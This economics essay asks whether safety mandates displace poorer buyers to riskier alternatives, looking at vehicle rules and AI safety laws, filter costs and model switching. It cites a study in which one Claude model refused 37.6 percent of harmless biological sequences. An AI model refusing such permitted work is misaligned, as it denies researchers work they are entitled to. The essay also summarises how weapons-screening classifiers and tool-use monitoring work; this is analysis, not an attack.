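Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted, spread through a voluntary commitment before it was required. In 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make it standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. In its 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA reported that about 90 percent of vehicles built in 2022 had it.

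Automatic braking has reached some cheaper cars. In *Sacrificing safety is not the way to make cars affordable*, IIHS president Harkey (2026) lists five models starting at under $30,000, including a Mazda at $24,550, that have it as standard and hold his institute's top safety award. The average new vehicle costs about $50,000. Harkey blames that price on size and on conveniences such as powered liftgates, though he accepts that high prices keep older, less safe vehicles on the road. IIHS helped to arrange the pledge and campaigns for such features, but the list prices are easy to check.

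This is a problem for the view that only a mandate brings safety to cheap products. Part of NHTSA's answer is that voluntary methods leave a gap. When it relied on its consumer rating program to promote electronic stability control and rear-visibility technology, only about 70 percent of vehicles had them. The braking pledge did better, possibly because nearly every manufacturer had signed it.

The other part is quality. The pledge covered only low speeds, but most deaths, injuries and damage happen in crashes at more than 25 miles per hour. Drivers can't easily tell braking that works at 20 miles per hour from braking that works at 60, so a cheap car can have the same advertised feature as an expensive one but protect its owner less. Pedestrian braking has the same problem. HLDI found it standard on 77 percent of 2023 models, almost as many as had ordinary automatic braking, even though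 it protects people who didn't pay for the car. But 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, where the systems performed worse. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that night-time performance has since improved but still varies significantly between models.

The 2024 rule sets minimum performance requirements, including tests with pedestrians in darkness. GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024) reports NHTSA's estimates that the rule would cost $354 million a year, or about $23 per vehicle, while saving 362 lives and reducing injuries by more than 24,000. That is under $1 million per life saved, even ignoring the injuries.

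The $23 estimate may be too low. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, after preliminary tests found that 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. If carmakers need two more years to fix this, the fix probably costs more than a small change to software and sensors. Even at ten times the estimate, though, the rule would add less than 1 percent to the price of the $24,550 Mazda.

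Harkey cites an NHTSA analysis that put the total cost to consumers of all federal vehicle safety standards at $38 billion in 2019, and their value to society at $881 billion. The cost comes to about $2,200 for each of the roughly 17 million new vehicles. That could well keep some people from buying a new car, although no single rule would. Because the benefits are about 23 times the costs, the standards as a whole are very unlikely to do more harm than good, but the ratio does not measure how the gains are divided between rich and poor.

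### How long poorer households wait

Poorer households own older cars. *Applying a Health Equity Lens to Work-Related Motor Vehicle Safety*, a research review, reports that in 2017 vehicles averaged 12.48 years old in households with incomes between $15,000 and $24,999, compared with 8.84 years in an income band starting at around $100,000. It also reports that 24.3 percent of lower-income households had no vehicle.

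In 2017, the average car in a poorer household dated from about 2005, when most new models didn't have ESC as standard. The average car in a better-off household dated from about 2008. If average car ages stayed the same, by mid-2020 the average car in the richer group would have been built after the ESC requirement. The poorer group would have reached that point by early 2024, about three and a half years later. The delay is probably longer for many poorer households, because their average car age of 12.48 years includes much older cars.

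A rule can't do much about this delay, which comes from buying used cars, but it can change which used cars have the feature. The first owner of a car chooses its equipment for every later owner and has little reason to think about their safety. Without the ESC rule, some of the cheapest new cars of 2012 would have been built without it and would now be among the cheapest used ones. Their buyers would be going without ESC rather than getting it late, since nobody adds it to a finished car.

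Used-car buyers also pay less for the feature than new-car buyers. In Jacobsen and van Benthem's simulation, used-car prices rose by about a fifth as much as new-car prices. If that proportion held for ESC, the average increase of $58 on a new car would have added about $12 to the price of a used one. Poorer households without a car pay nothing and could benefit from pedestrian braking on other people's cars.

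Very few people would hold on to an old car because of an increase this small. The scrapping rates and elasticities from the same research imply that adding $12 to the value of a 15-year-old car would keep about 270 cars in every million from being scrapped that year. Those cars may also be no more dangerous than new cars would have been without the rule, in which case no amount of displacement could make the rule harmful. Suppose instead that an old car is 30 percent more dangerous than a new one without ESC, and that ESC cuts the risk in a new car by 15 percent. With h0 = 100, h1 = 85 and hA = 130, break-even displacement is 15/45, or a third of all buyers, and the ESC rule cannot have displaced nearly that many.

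### India's six-airbag proposal

In India, the alternative to a cheap new car is often a motorcycle or scooter. In January 2022 the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways published a draft rule that would have required six airbags in new cars with seats for up to eight passengers, starting that October. Indian law already required two at the front. The other four would protect people in side impacts, with a torso airbag for each front occupant and a curtain airbag along each side of the car to protect heads.

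R. C. Bhargava, the chairman of Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, argued that the rule would make small cars more expensive and so keep families from moving up from two-wheelers to cars. In September 2022 the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, postponed the rule to October 2023, citing supply-chain problems. In September 2023 he said that the government didn't want to make six airbags compulsory. The government had just launched a crash-rating program, Bharat NCAP, which he expected to push carmakers in the same direction.

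Bhargava was right about the danger of two-wheelers. By the ministry's count, their riders were about 44 percent of the 168,000 people who died on India's roads in 2022, while people in cars, taxis and other light vehicles were about one in eight. Those shares don't give the risk per mile, because India has several times as many two-wheelers as cars. But the risk is plainly higher for a rider, who has no belt, airbag or steel shell.

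The break-even point depends on how much more dangerous a two-wheeler is than a car. Suppose the extra airbags would cut the risk of death in a car by 10 percent. If a two-wheeler is three times as dangerous as a car without the extra airbags, the mandate breaks even when 0.1/2.1, or about 5 percent, of car buyers switch to two-wheelers. If it is ten times as dangerous, the break-even share is 0.1/9.1, or about 1 percent. Both figures are far below the threshold for American drivers who keep an old car.

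The government put the cost of the four airbags at no more than $75, while the market research firm JATO Dynamics estimated at least $231. India's cheapest cars then cost about $4,500, so their prices would have risen by between 1.7 and 5 percent. If each 1 percent increase drove away 1 percent of buyers, and they all stayed on two-wheelers, the mandate would have displaced the same percentage of buyers of those cars. That overlaps with the break-even range, so the carmakers' argument was plausible for those buyers. It was much weaker for the rest of the market, where the airbags are a smaller part of the price and a buyer who gives up one car can choose a cheaper one. Even among buyers of the cheapest models, some would have bought used cars instead of staying on two-wheelers.

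Sales data can't settle the question because the rule never took effect. The closest test came in 2019 and 2020, when India required anti-lock brakes and a driver's airbag in new cars and then tightened its emission limits. Car sales fell from 3.4 million in the year to March 2019 to 3.1 million in the year to March 2022, while two-wheeler sales fell much further, from about 21 million to 13.5 million. A large shift from cars to two-wheelers would, if anything, have raised two-wheeler sales. But the pandemic hit both markets, the new limits also made two-wheelers more expensive, and sales figures don't count families that kept their old scooters.

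Carmakers' later decisions count against the claim that the airbags were unaffordable. Hyundai made six airbags standard on all its Indian models in October 2023. During 2025 Maruti Suzuki did the same for several of its cheapest cars, including the Alto K10, the successor to the kind of car Bhargava had defended. The delay may have helped by giving suppliers time to expand, but it also left buyers of those cars without the extra airbags for two to three years.

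The Indian government could have offset the cost of the airbag rule with a tax cut. In September 2025 it cut the sales tax on small cars from 28 to 18 percent, which lowers the price by about 8 percent if the carmaker passes it on. That is more than the highest estimate of what the airbags would have added. If the government had paired the airbag rule with a tax cut of that size in 2022, small cars would have been cheaper than before, and the rule would not have displaced buyers.

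### Infant seats and the break-even formula

The American proposal to require safety seats for infants on planes had a more dangerous combination of cost and risk. Newman and colleagues put the threshold at 5.4 percent of families in their central case and at about 5 to 10 percent overall. They listed their inputs, so anyone can recalculate the threshold with the break-even formula.

Take two adults and an infant, and count deaths per 100 million flights. Each passenger's average risk was 27.7, so the adults' combined risk was 55.4. About 30 percent of deaths happened in crashes that somebody survived, and only in those could a safety seat help. In such crashes, the study assumed, an infant on a lap has 1.25 times an average passenger's risk, and an infant in a safety seat has half of it. The infant's total risk is therefore

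27.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 1.25) = 29.8 on a lap, and

27.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 23.5 in a safety seat.

Adding the adults gives h0 = 85.2 and h1 = 78.9 for the whole family.

Driving replaces each flight with 300 miles on the road. The average death rate was 1.5 per 100 million miles. Newman and colleagues multiplied it by 1.5, because a family car carries more people than most, and by 0.3, because parents with a baby on board drive carefully. That makes hA = 300 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.3 = 202.5. The break-even displacement is

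(85.2 − 78.9) / (202.5 − 78.9) = 6.3 / 123.6,

or about 5 percent, close to their own figure.

The seat protects one of the family's three members, and only in some crashes, so it removes about 7 percent of the family's risk. Driving exposes all three and multiplies their risk by about 2.4. The rule therefore does net harm even if only a small share of families switch to driving. That share is small partly because flying is already so safe. If flying were twice as risky, about 28 percent of families could switch before the rule did net harm.

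The price increase was 45 percent for the average party, but the FAA pointed out that the cost of a trip would double for one adult traveling with an infant. It added that many parents of infants haven't reached their best-paid years. So a single parent would have faced the biggest increase, often with the least money to cover it.

Supporters of the rule had reasonable replies. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended it and said that no data supported the worry about driving. That statement prompted Newman and colleagues to do their study. Others argued that airlines could give infants empty seats or spread the cost over all tickets. The FAA answered that planes were 83 percent full on average, and fuller on busy routes, so most families would have to buy the ticket.

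Spreading the cost across all passengers would have reduced displacement only if families with infants were more sensitive to price than other passengers, as the FAA thought they were. Infants are about 1 percent of passengers, so a free seat for each of them would raise everyone's fare by about 1 percent. If all passengers respond to price in the same way, that increase would drive away about as many travelers as a 45 percent increase for the few who fly with infants.

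The FAA assumed that about 14 percent of families would drive, but that figure could be wrong by a wide margin without changing the decision. The agency found only three infants in 32 years whom a safety seat would have saved, and none in the last 17. It argued that the rule would do more harm than good even if its estimate of the harm was three or five times too high.

Newman and colleagues estimated that, at $200 per round trip, the rule would cost $1.3 billion for each death prevented, even if no families switched to driving. In an editorial in the same issue, Bishai (2003) contrasted the identifiable victims of air crashes with a larger number of predictable deaths on the road. People can picture a baby thrown from a parent's arms, but they rarely trace a highway accident back to the price of a plane ticket.

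### When displacement matters

| Rule | Price increase | What displaced people use | Break-even displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking, United States | About $23, or 0.1% of a cheap new car | An older car | Not estimated, but displacement would be tiny |
| Stability control, United States | $58 on average, up to $479 on some cars | An older car | About 33%, on assumed risks |
| Six airbags, India | 1.7 to 5% of the cheapest cars | A motorcycle or scooter | 1 to 5%, on assumed risks |
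| Infant seats on planes, United States | 45% of the average family's trip | A long drive | 5.4% |

Buyers switching to an alternative threatened to cancel a rule's benefit when the price rose a lot relative to what they could afford and the alternative was much more dangerous than the product they gave up. The infant-seat rule met both conditions. In India the alternative was dangerous but the price increase was modest, and the outcome depended on whether four airbags cost $75 or $231. The American car rules met neither condition.

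The size of the safety gain matters as much as the danger of the alternative. If a required seat removes only 7 percent of a family's risk, a few families switching to a more dangerous alternative can cancel the benefit. Stability control removed enough risk that requiring it would have improved safety overall even if some buyers had been priced out, and it cost so little that hardly any were.

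## What AI safety rules cost and how much of it reaches users

Most duties in current AI laws, such as writing a safety framework or paying for an audit, cost a company the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Other safeguards, such as a filter that checks each answer, cost more as people use the product more, just as a carmaker pays for airbags again with each car it sells. For poorer users, whether a cost is fixed or rises with use often matters more than the total.

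### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of frontier models, which their laws define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Gluck (2026) compares the first two laws in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the third.

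| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Pay for an independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| File a statement with the state and pay a fee | No | Every two years | Every year |

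A safety framework describes how a company looks for and limits catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York specifies which tests a company must run, so the cost depends partly on how thorough the company chooses to be.

The state laws overlap, so a company that complies with one has done much of the work for the others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a developer put the required information in a system card, a document that large developers already publish with new models. The act also notes that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks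 voluntarily. As with stability control in cars, the rule costs only what companies must spend beyond their existing plans.

California's law could have been much more expensive. The governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required annual audits and a way to shut a model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called its replacement "a very light-touch approach."

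The EU AI Act applies to more companies because it regulates uses of AI as well as models. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for sorting job applications, must control the quality of its data, keep records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

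The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image tools if such images are foreseeable and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Anyone offering an image generator in Europe will probably have to filter requests or results, which adds a small cost to every image.

### Five kinds of cost

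| Kind of cost | Example | Evidence on its size |
|---|---|---|
| Once per firm | Safety framework, audit, state filing | Official estimates for similar paperwork; audit prices are a guess |
| Once per model or system | Release report, risk tests, conformity assessment | A European estimate from 2021 |
| Per query | Filters that check requests and answers | Measurements from one developer |
| Per user | Identity or age check | No estimate, and none of the four laws requires one |
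| Delay | Testing or assessment that holds up a release | Guesses |

Costs that recur every year, such as Illinois's audit, belong in the first row because they don't grow with the number of users.

Audit prices are a guess because the market barely exists. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that auditors have about a year and a half to build expertise before audits become mandatory in 2028. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take at most 1 percent of a covered company's revenue, since the smallest companies covered have revenue of $500 million. For a company with a billion users, it would cost half a cent per user.

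### Published estimates

The European Commission's main estimate, made in 2021 before the AI Act became law, was that a company with normal business procedures would spend about €10,000 at most to meet the requirements for a high-risk system. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500 for some systems. Across the EU, the Commission expected companies to spend €100 million to €500 million a year on compliance and about €100 million on verification.

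These figures were based on the assumption that technical standards explaining how to comply would be ready, but the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had promised to follow the act early. From their 44 replies, it estimated that missing standards would raise costs by an average of 34 percent, or €68 million to €204 million a year.

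The 2021 figures also left out duties that legislators added later, including one to train staff in using AI. In the survey, 54 percent of those who answered said this duty had cost them extra because they weren't sure what it required. About a third put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and a sixth at up to €50,000. A vaguely worded duty may therefore cost some companies more than the Commission expected them to spend on a whole high-risk system.

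Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission expected simpler rules for smaller companies to save at least €225 million a year. That is more than the low end of its 2021 cost estimate for all high-risk systems, €200 million, so at least one of the figures is probably far off. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that it had no reliable calculation of what the act costs businesses, since most of it had not yet taken effect.

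*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews American estimates. None covers the three frontier laws, but some cover similar work. For new California privacy rules, economists working for the state estimated that a business would need 120 hours, or $6,768 at $56.40 an hour, to assess the risks of how it handles personal data. Letting customers opt out of automated decisions would take programmers 240 to 360 hours, or $21,874 to $32,810. Rinehart notes that a small business might have to hire a consultant at about $148 an hour, raising the cost of the risk assessment to $17,760.

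The closest match to the frontier laws is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden for developers of the most advanced models. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, each company would spend about $33,500 a year. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company estimated $570,000 to $815,500 a year, 17 to 24 times as much. For a developer with 500 million users, even the highest estimate is less than a fifth of a cent per user a year.

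Rinehart then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. For California's risk assessment, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year, and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. For the Commerce Department's rule, Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280.

Rinehart concluded that the official figures are probably too low, though he calls all of these estimates "heroic." The evidence is mixed for the first year because ChatGPT's estimate for the Commerce Department's rule is below the official one. It is more consistent for later years, for which all three models gave higher figures than California did. But nobody compared the models' answers with what companies actually spent, and a model asked to play a compliance officer may just repeat common complaints about regulation.

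His ten-year totals also seem to be ten times too high. He values California's risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. The state's figures are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. With his 2 percent discount rate, these add up to $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion. The hours per company are more useful than these totals, and they amount to a modest one-off cost.

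### Automating the paperwork

AI may make much of this work cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI agents will be able to run safety tests, write transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. They suggest that some rules should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. The proposal is an attempt at common ground, since the two place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI.

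They also list work that AI can't take over. Guarding a data center requires people on site, and some tests need humans to try to trick the model. More capable AI also doesn't shorten a compulsory waiting period.

Automation would help small companies most because paperwork takes a larger share of their revenue. The savings could shrink if regulators respond to cheaper testing by asking for more of it, although users would then get more safety for the same money. Automation would do little to lower large companies' prices, since their paperwork already costs almost nothing per user.

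### What filters cost per query

The best measurements come from Anthropic, which protects its Claude models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

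A year later, Anthropic had a version that needed much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design. The first stage is a very simple check that reads the model's internal calculations, which the model performs anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more computation. The refusal rate on real traffic fell to 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. Someone who sent Claude ten harmless requests a day would run into about two refusals a year, instead of 14 at the old rate.

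*Exstill* (2026), a later paper on processing AI models efficiently, reports Anthropic's estimate that the new overhead is roughly 1 percent. This fits the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, who first built a more accurate classifier that used about 50 percent more computing than the 2025 system. Its overhead would be about 36 percent of the model's computing. They then cut that overhead by a factor of 40, to 0.9 percent. The check is rough because the systems protected different versions of Claude.

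Other safeguards may cost more. Anthropic's figures cover filters for one group of dangers, and a law that also required filters for fraud or bad medical advice would increase the cost. *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI monitors its Astra model whenever the model uses tools, such as a web browser, and describes the computing cost as significant without giving a number.

Refusal rates also differ widely between users, which an average doesn't show. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences, some harmless and some for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 percent. The smaller, cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the sequences, including those for toxins. A biologist could therefore lose far more from a safeguard than a typical user does, even if the price stays the same. Some of these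 refusals may come from the models' training and not from a separate filter.

### How a cost becomes a price

Suppose that a company sells q subscriptions at price p, and that each costs c to serve. The company also spends a fixed sum F on compliance. Its profit is

(p − c) × q − F.

A company that raises its price earns more from each customer but loses some customers, so it looks for the price that brings in the most profit. A one-off cost, F, is the same at every price, so it doesn't change which price is best. In the short run, a profitable company has no reason to pass that cost on, because if a higher price would earn more, it could have charged that price already.

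A rise in c is different, because the company pays it again for every customer it keeps. If fierce competition has already pushed the price down to c, the whole increase reaches the customer and pass-through is 100 percent. A company with no competitors passes on less if demand falls along a straight line, q = a − b × p. Its best price is then

p = (a/b + c) / 2,

so a $1 increase in c raises the price by 50 cents. If demand instead falls by a constant percentage for each 1 percent rise in price, pass-through is more than 100 percent. At a 3 percent fall, a $1 cost adds $1.50. Nobody has measured which description fits AI subscriptions best.

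Fixed costs still reach users if they make a product unprofitable, because the company will close it or never launch it. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that Europe's privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store. Losing products this way doesn't raise the price of the remaining ones, unless having fewer competitors lets companies charge more.

Over several years, companies have to earn back their fixed costs or stop investing, so dividing a one-off cost by the number of users gives a reasonable guide to the most the cost is likely to add to the price.

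### Two companies with different bills

Suppose a large developer with 500 million users spends $50 million to comply with a rule, and a small company with 20,000 users spends $500,000. The large developer pays 10 cents per user, while the small company pays $25, or 250 times as much.

If both companies sell a plan for $5 a month, or $60 a year, and pass on the full cost in one year, the large company's price rises by 0.2 percent and the small one's by 42 percent. The small company probably couldn't raise its price that much, because its customers would switch to the large one. It would have to absorb the cost, find investors to cover it or close.

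Current published estimates for a company of this size are much lower than $500,000. The European Commission's highest figures for a high-risk system are €10,000 for compliance and €7,500 for verification, which together come to €0.88 per user for 20,000 users. California's highest figure for automated decisions is $32,810, or $1.64 per user. The $25 case assumes a cost of $500,000, about 15 times California's figure. A company could face that cost if it needed lawyers, outside testers and new software all at once.

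A rule that regulates uses of AI can cost much more per customer. Ball's fictional dentist might pay $20 a month for a chatbot. A risk assessment at California's official cost of $6,768 would cost as much as 28 years of that subscription. But California's rule covers only about 52,000 larger businesses, so it wouldn't apply to most dentists.

### Why a fixed charge weighs more on cheap products

A charge that is the same for every user raises the price of a cheap product by a larger percentage than the price of an expensive one. For example, shipping costs the same for a pound of good coffee as for a pound of poor coffee, so it makes the good coffee relatively cheaper, and distant buyers choose it more often. This is called the Alchian-Allen effect, after the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen, who described it in a 1964 textbook.

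Suppose a rule requires an identity check that costs $25 per user, and providers pass the full cost on to users in the first year.

| Plan | Yearly price before | Yearly price after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $60 | $85 | 42% |
| Expensive | $240 | $265 | 10% |

The expensive plan now costs about three times as much as the cheap one, down from four times. Some buyers will decide the better plan is worth the difference. If it also has better safeguards, the charge will have led them to choose a safer system.

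The poorest users may be unable to make that choice, because the cheapest legal option has become 42 percent more expensive. The effect also applies only if both products carry the charge. An open-weight model downloaded without an identity check is still free, so it gains appeal relative to both plans.

Filters can have a similar effect on cheap models. A filter that adds 1 percent to the cost of running a large model would add 10 percent for a model that costs a tenth as much to run. A provider can use a smaller filter for a smaller model, and a check that reads the model's own calculations gets cheaper along with the model. But the 1 percent that Anthropic measured on its large Opus model may be too low an estimate for the cheap models that most poorer users have. If safety rules added the same percentage to every model's price, relative prices would not change.

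### Compared with ordinary price changes

AI companies often change their prices by far more than these amounts. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price that software companies pay for its o3 model by 80 percent. Anthropic's smallest model, Claude 3 Haiku, launched in March 2024 at 25 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) of input, and its more capable successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, launched in October 2025 at $1. A 1 percent increase in computing costs would be hard to notice among changes like these. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of its cheap plan, which is worth about $55, more than twice the $25 in the small company's case.

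These comparisons show that a small compliance cost is unlikely to decide whether people can afford AI, but it could still affect which product they choose. If computing becomes cheaper, unregulated products become cheaper too, so the price gap that the rule creates remains.

Falling prices also make delay expensive. If the price of a given level of ability halved every year and a rule delayed every new model by three months, users would pay the price from three months earlier, which is 19 percent higher. With a six-month delay, they would pay 41 percent more. Under these assumptions, even a short mandatory delay costs users far more than Anthropic's filters do.

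None of the three state laws imposes a waiting period, and they let developers publish the required report on the day of release. The EU requires a conformity assessment before sale, but the requirement has not yet taken effect, so how long it will delay products is unknown. The rate at which prices fall is also uncertain, so the 19 percent figure is only an illustration.

### What happens to free services

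A free service could start charging to cover a small cost, but even a price of 10 cents would require users to enter payment details. Many would leave, and the service would lose the advertising income they bring in and the chance that they might subscribe later.

Lowering usage limits is simpler. If a company sets aside enough computing for each free user to send 100 messages a week, a safeguard that adds 1 percent to the computing each message needs would reduce that to 99, a difference few people would notice. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which added 23.7 percent, would reduce it to 81. The company could also keep the limit at 100 and answer more of the messages with a smaller model, which users may find harder to detect. If that model has weaker safeguards, the rule could make some answers less safe without anyone leaving the service.

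Advertising raises revenue without reducing what users can do. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, on the free plan and its cheapest paid plan. Its aim was to raise revenue generally, and there is no evidence that safety rules played a part. But once a service has advertisements, it can easily show a few more to cover a new cost.

A per-user cost can be hard for a company to absorb. If an age check costs $1 and a free user in a poor country brings in 50 cents a year, the company needs two years to recover the money, and many users won't stay that long. That could lead the company to withdraw from the country.

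Companies can also delay a launch in places where the rules are strict. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions about privacy. This shows how a company may respond to a rule, but it is little evidence of how safety mandates affect poorer users, because the delay involved privacy law and affected rich and poor Europeans alike.

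## Where cost-sensitive AI users go

Users switch AI models far more often than drivers switch cars, mostly for reasons unrelated to regulation. Anyone measuring the effect of a safety mandate has to separate it from this ordinary switching. The best direct evidence of a digital rule displacing users comes from the pornography industry.

### How long AI models stay in use

Drivers decide when to scrap their old cars, but the provider of a hosted AI model decides when to retire it. When the provider switches a model off, everyone still using it has to move, usually to a newer model from the same provider. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it for as long as they have a suitable computer.

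*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that hosted AI models have a median service life of 16 months, ranging from 10 months at Google to 18 at OpenAI. The estimate covers 141 model versions and uses the retirement dates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral publish.

Most users leave a model long before its developer retires it. Zhang and colleagues tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, an online marketplace where app makers buy access to hundreds of models and can switch by changing a name in their code. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and kept about 4 percent after a year. Developers typically gave final notice of a model's retirement 11 months after its release, when it had 2.5 percent of its peak share.

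An older model's share could have fallen without customers leaving, because spending on OpenRouter was growing quickly and new customers may have chosen newer models. Among leading models still on sale after a year, the typical one earned only 8 percent less than it had after its launch period. To check whether existing customers were switching, Zhang and colleagues looked at 277 apps. An older model's share fell by about 5 percent a week within a given app, compared with about 7 percent across the marketplace, so the apps themselves were moving to newer models.

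How quickly users switch depends on the task. A leading model's share halved in nine weeks in programming, 29 in role-play and 38 in health, and didn't fall at all in translation. Small firms may also switch more slowly than large ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that a buyer has to test a new model and adapt its own software. A company with heavy use recovers that expense within weeks, but one with little use may never do so. They didn't measure this difference, but if they are right, many small firms probably keep an old hosted model until the provider switches it off.

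| | Old car | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when it goes out of use | Its owner | The provider | Each person or company running a copy |
| How long it lasts | 12.8 years on average so far, for cars now on US roads | About 16 months | No limit |
| What happens to its price when more people want it | It rises | It rarely changes | Hosts can add computers, so it stays near the cost of running the model |

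The Gruenspecht effect depends on used-car prices rising, and the comparison between cars and AI models fails at that step. Nobody can resell a hosted model, and developers of closed models (whose parameters are kept private) change their list prices in only about one month in twenty. A user can therefore avoid a newly regulated model by staying on an older hosted one, but only for about a year, until the provider ends access to it.

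A mandate could still slow users' move to newer versions by delaying releases. In Zhang and colleagues' economic model, each release costs a company a fixed sum for testing, safety work and setup, so the company has a reason to save up small improvements and release them together. If a mandate raises that sum, the company waits for a larger improvement, and its users spend longer on the old version. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how much longer. The paperwork that current laws require is probably too cheap to delay releases much, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a long compulsory test would delay them more.

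Open-weight models are more like old cars, except that they never wear out. In practice most users abandon them quickly too. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed records from OpenRouter's marketplace. In late 2024 two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of all open-weight use there. A year later no open-weight model had more than a quarter. Because DeepSeek's models were still on sale, some users who had left them were able to return a few months later.

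OpenRouter's records leave out models that people run on their own computers, where old open-weight models could stay in use longest. Nobody knows how many people use AI this way or how old their models are.

### How strongly users respond to price

Three studies of OpenRouter data give very different answers to this question.

| Study | What it compares | Fall in use when price rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
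| Aubakirova and colleagues | All models, ignoring differences in quality | 0.05 to 0.07% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models of similar measured ability | About 0.7% |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same open-weight model sold by different hosts | About 1.1% |

Price matters more when products are more alike. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's price against its total use and found almost no relationship. But expensive models also tend to be better, which attracts users whom the price would otherwise put off. The plot is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if one model's price rose and nothing else about it changed.

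Zhang and colleagues controlled for each model's ability, speed and developer, but they had no good source of price changes unrelated to quality. They therefore treat 0.7 as a comparison between models, not as a measured reaction to a price rise. If expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, the true response is larger. Another reason to suspect a larger response is that a company whose customers responded so weakly could earn more by raising its price, yet companies don't do this.

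Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, came closest to isolating the effect of price. Many companies host the same open-weight model, so the researchers could compare daily sales of identical models at different prices. Their estimate of price elasticity was 0.55 before they allowed for differences between models and about 1.1 when they compared hosts of the same model. The higher estimate measures how readily customers change hosts, which is easier than changing models or giving up AI, so the response across the whole market should be smaller.

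Quality matters far more than price in these data. Zhang and colleagues found that a model one standard deviation more capable than another had about 15 times its share of use. By their estimates, a developer would have to cut its price by about 98 percent for the same gain. That extreme figure would be smaller if the true price response is larger than their estimate of 0.7.

These estimates suggest how many users a compliance cost might drive away. Anthropic's current filters add about 1 percent to the cost of computing. If the company raised its prices by the same percentage, it would lose roughly 0.7 to 1.1 percent of its use. Its 2025 filters added 23.7 percent, and the same calculation gives a loss of 14 to 21 percent. The second range is close to the 23 percent break-even displacement in the invented example with harms of 10, 7 and 20. It probably overstates displacement, since some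 of those customers would buy less AI or choose another regulated model.

The existing price gap suggests the same thing. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the price. Nagle told MIT Sloan that some companies don't switch because of valid concerns, such as the cost of moving to a new model, and others because of misconceptions.

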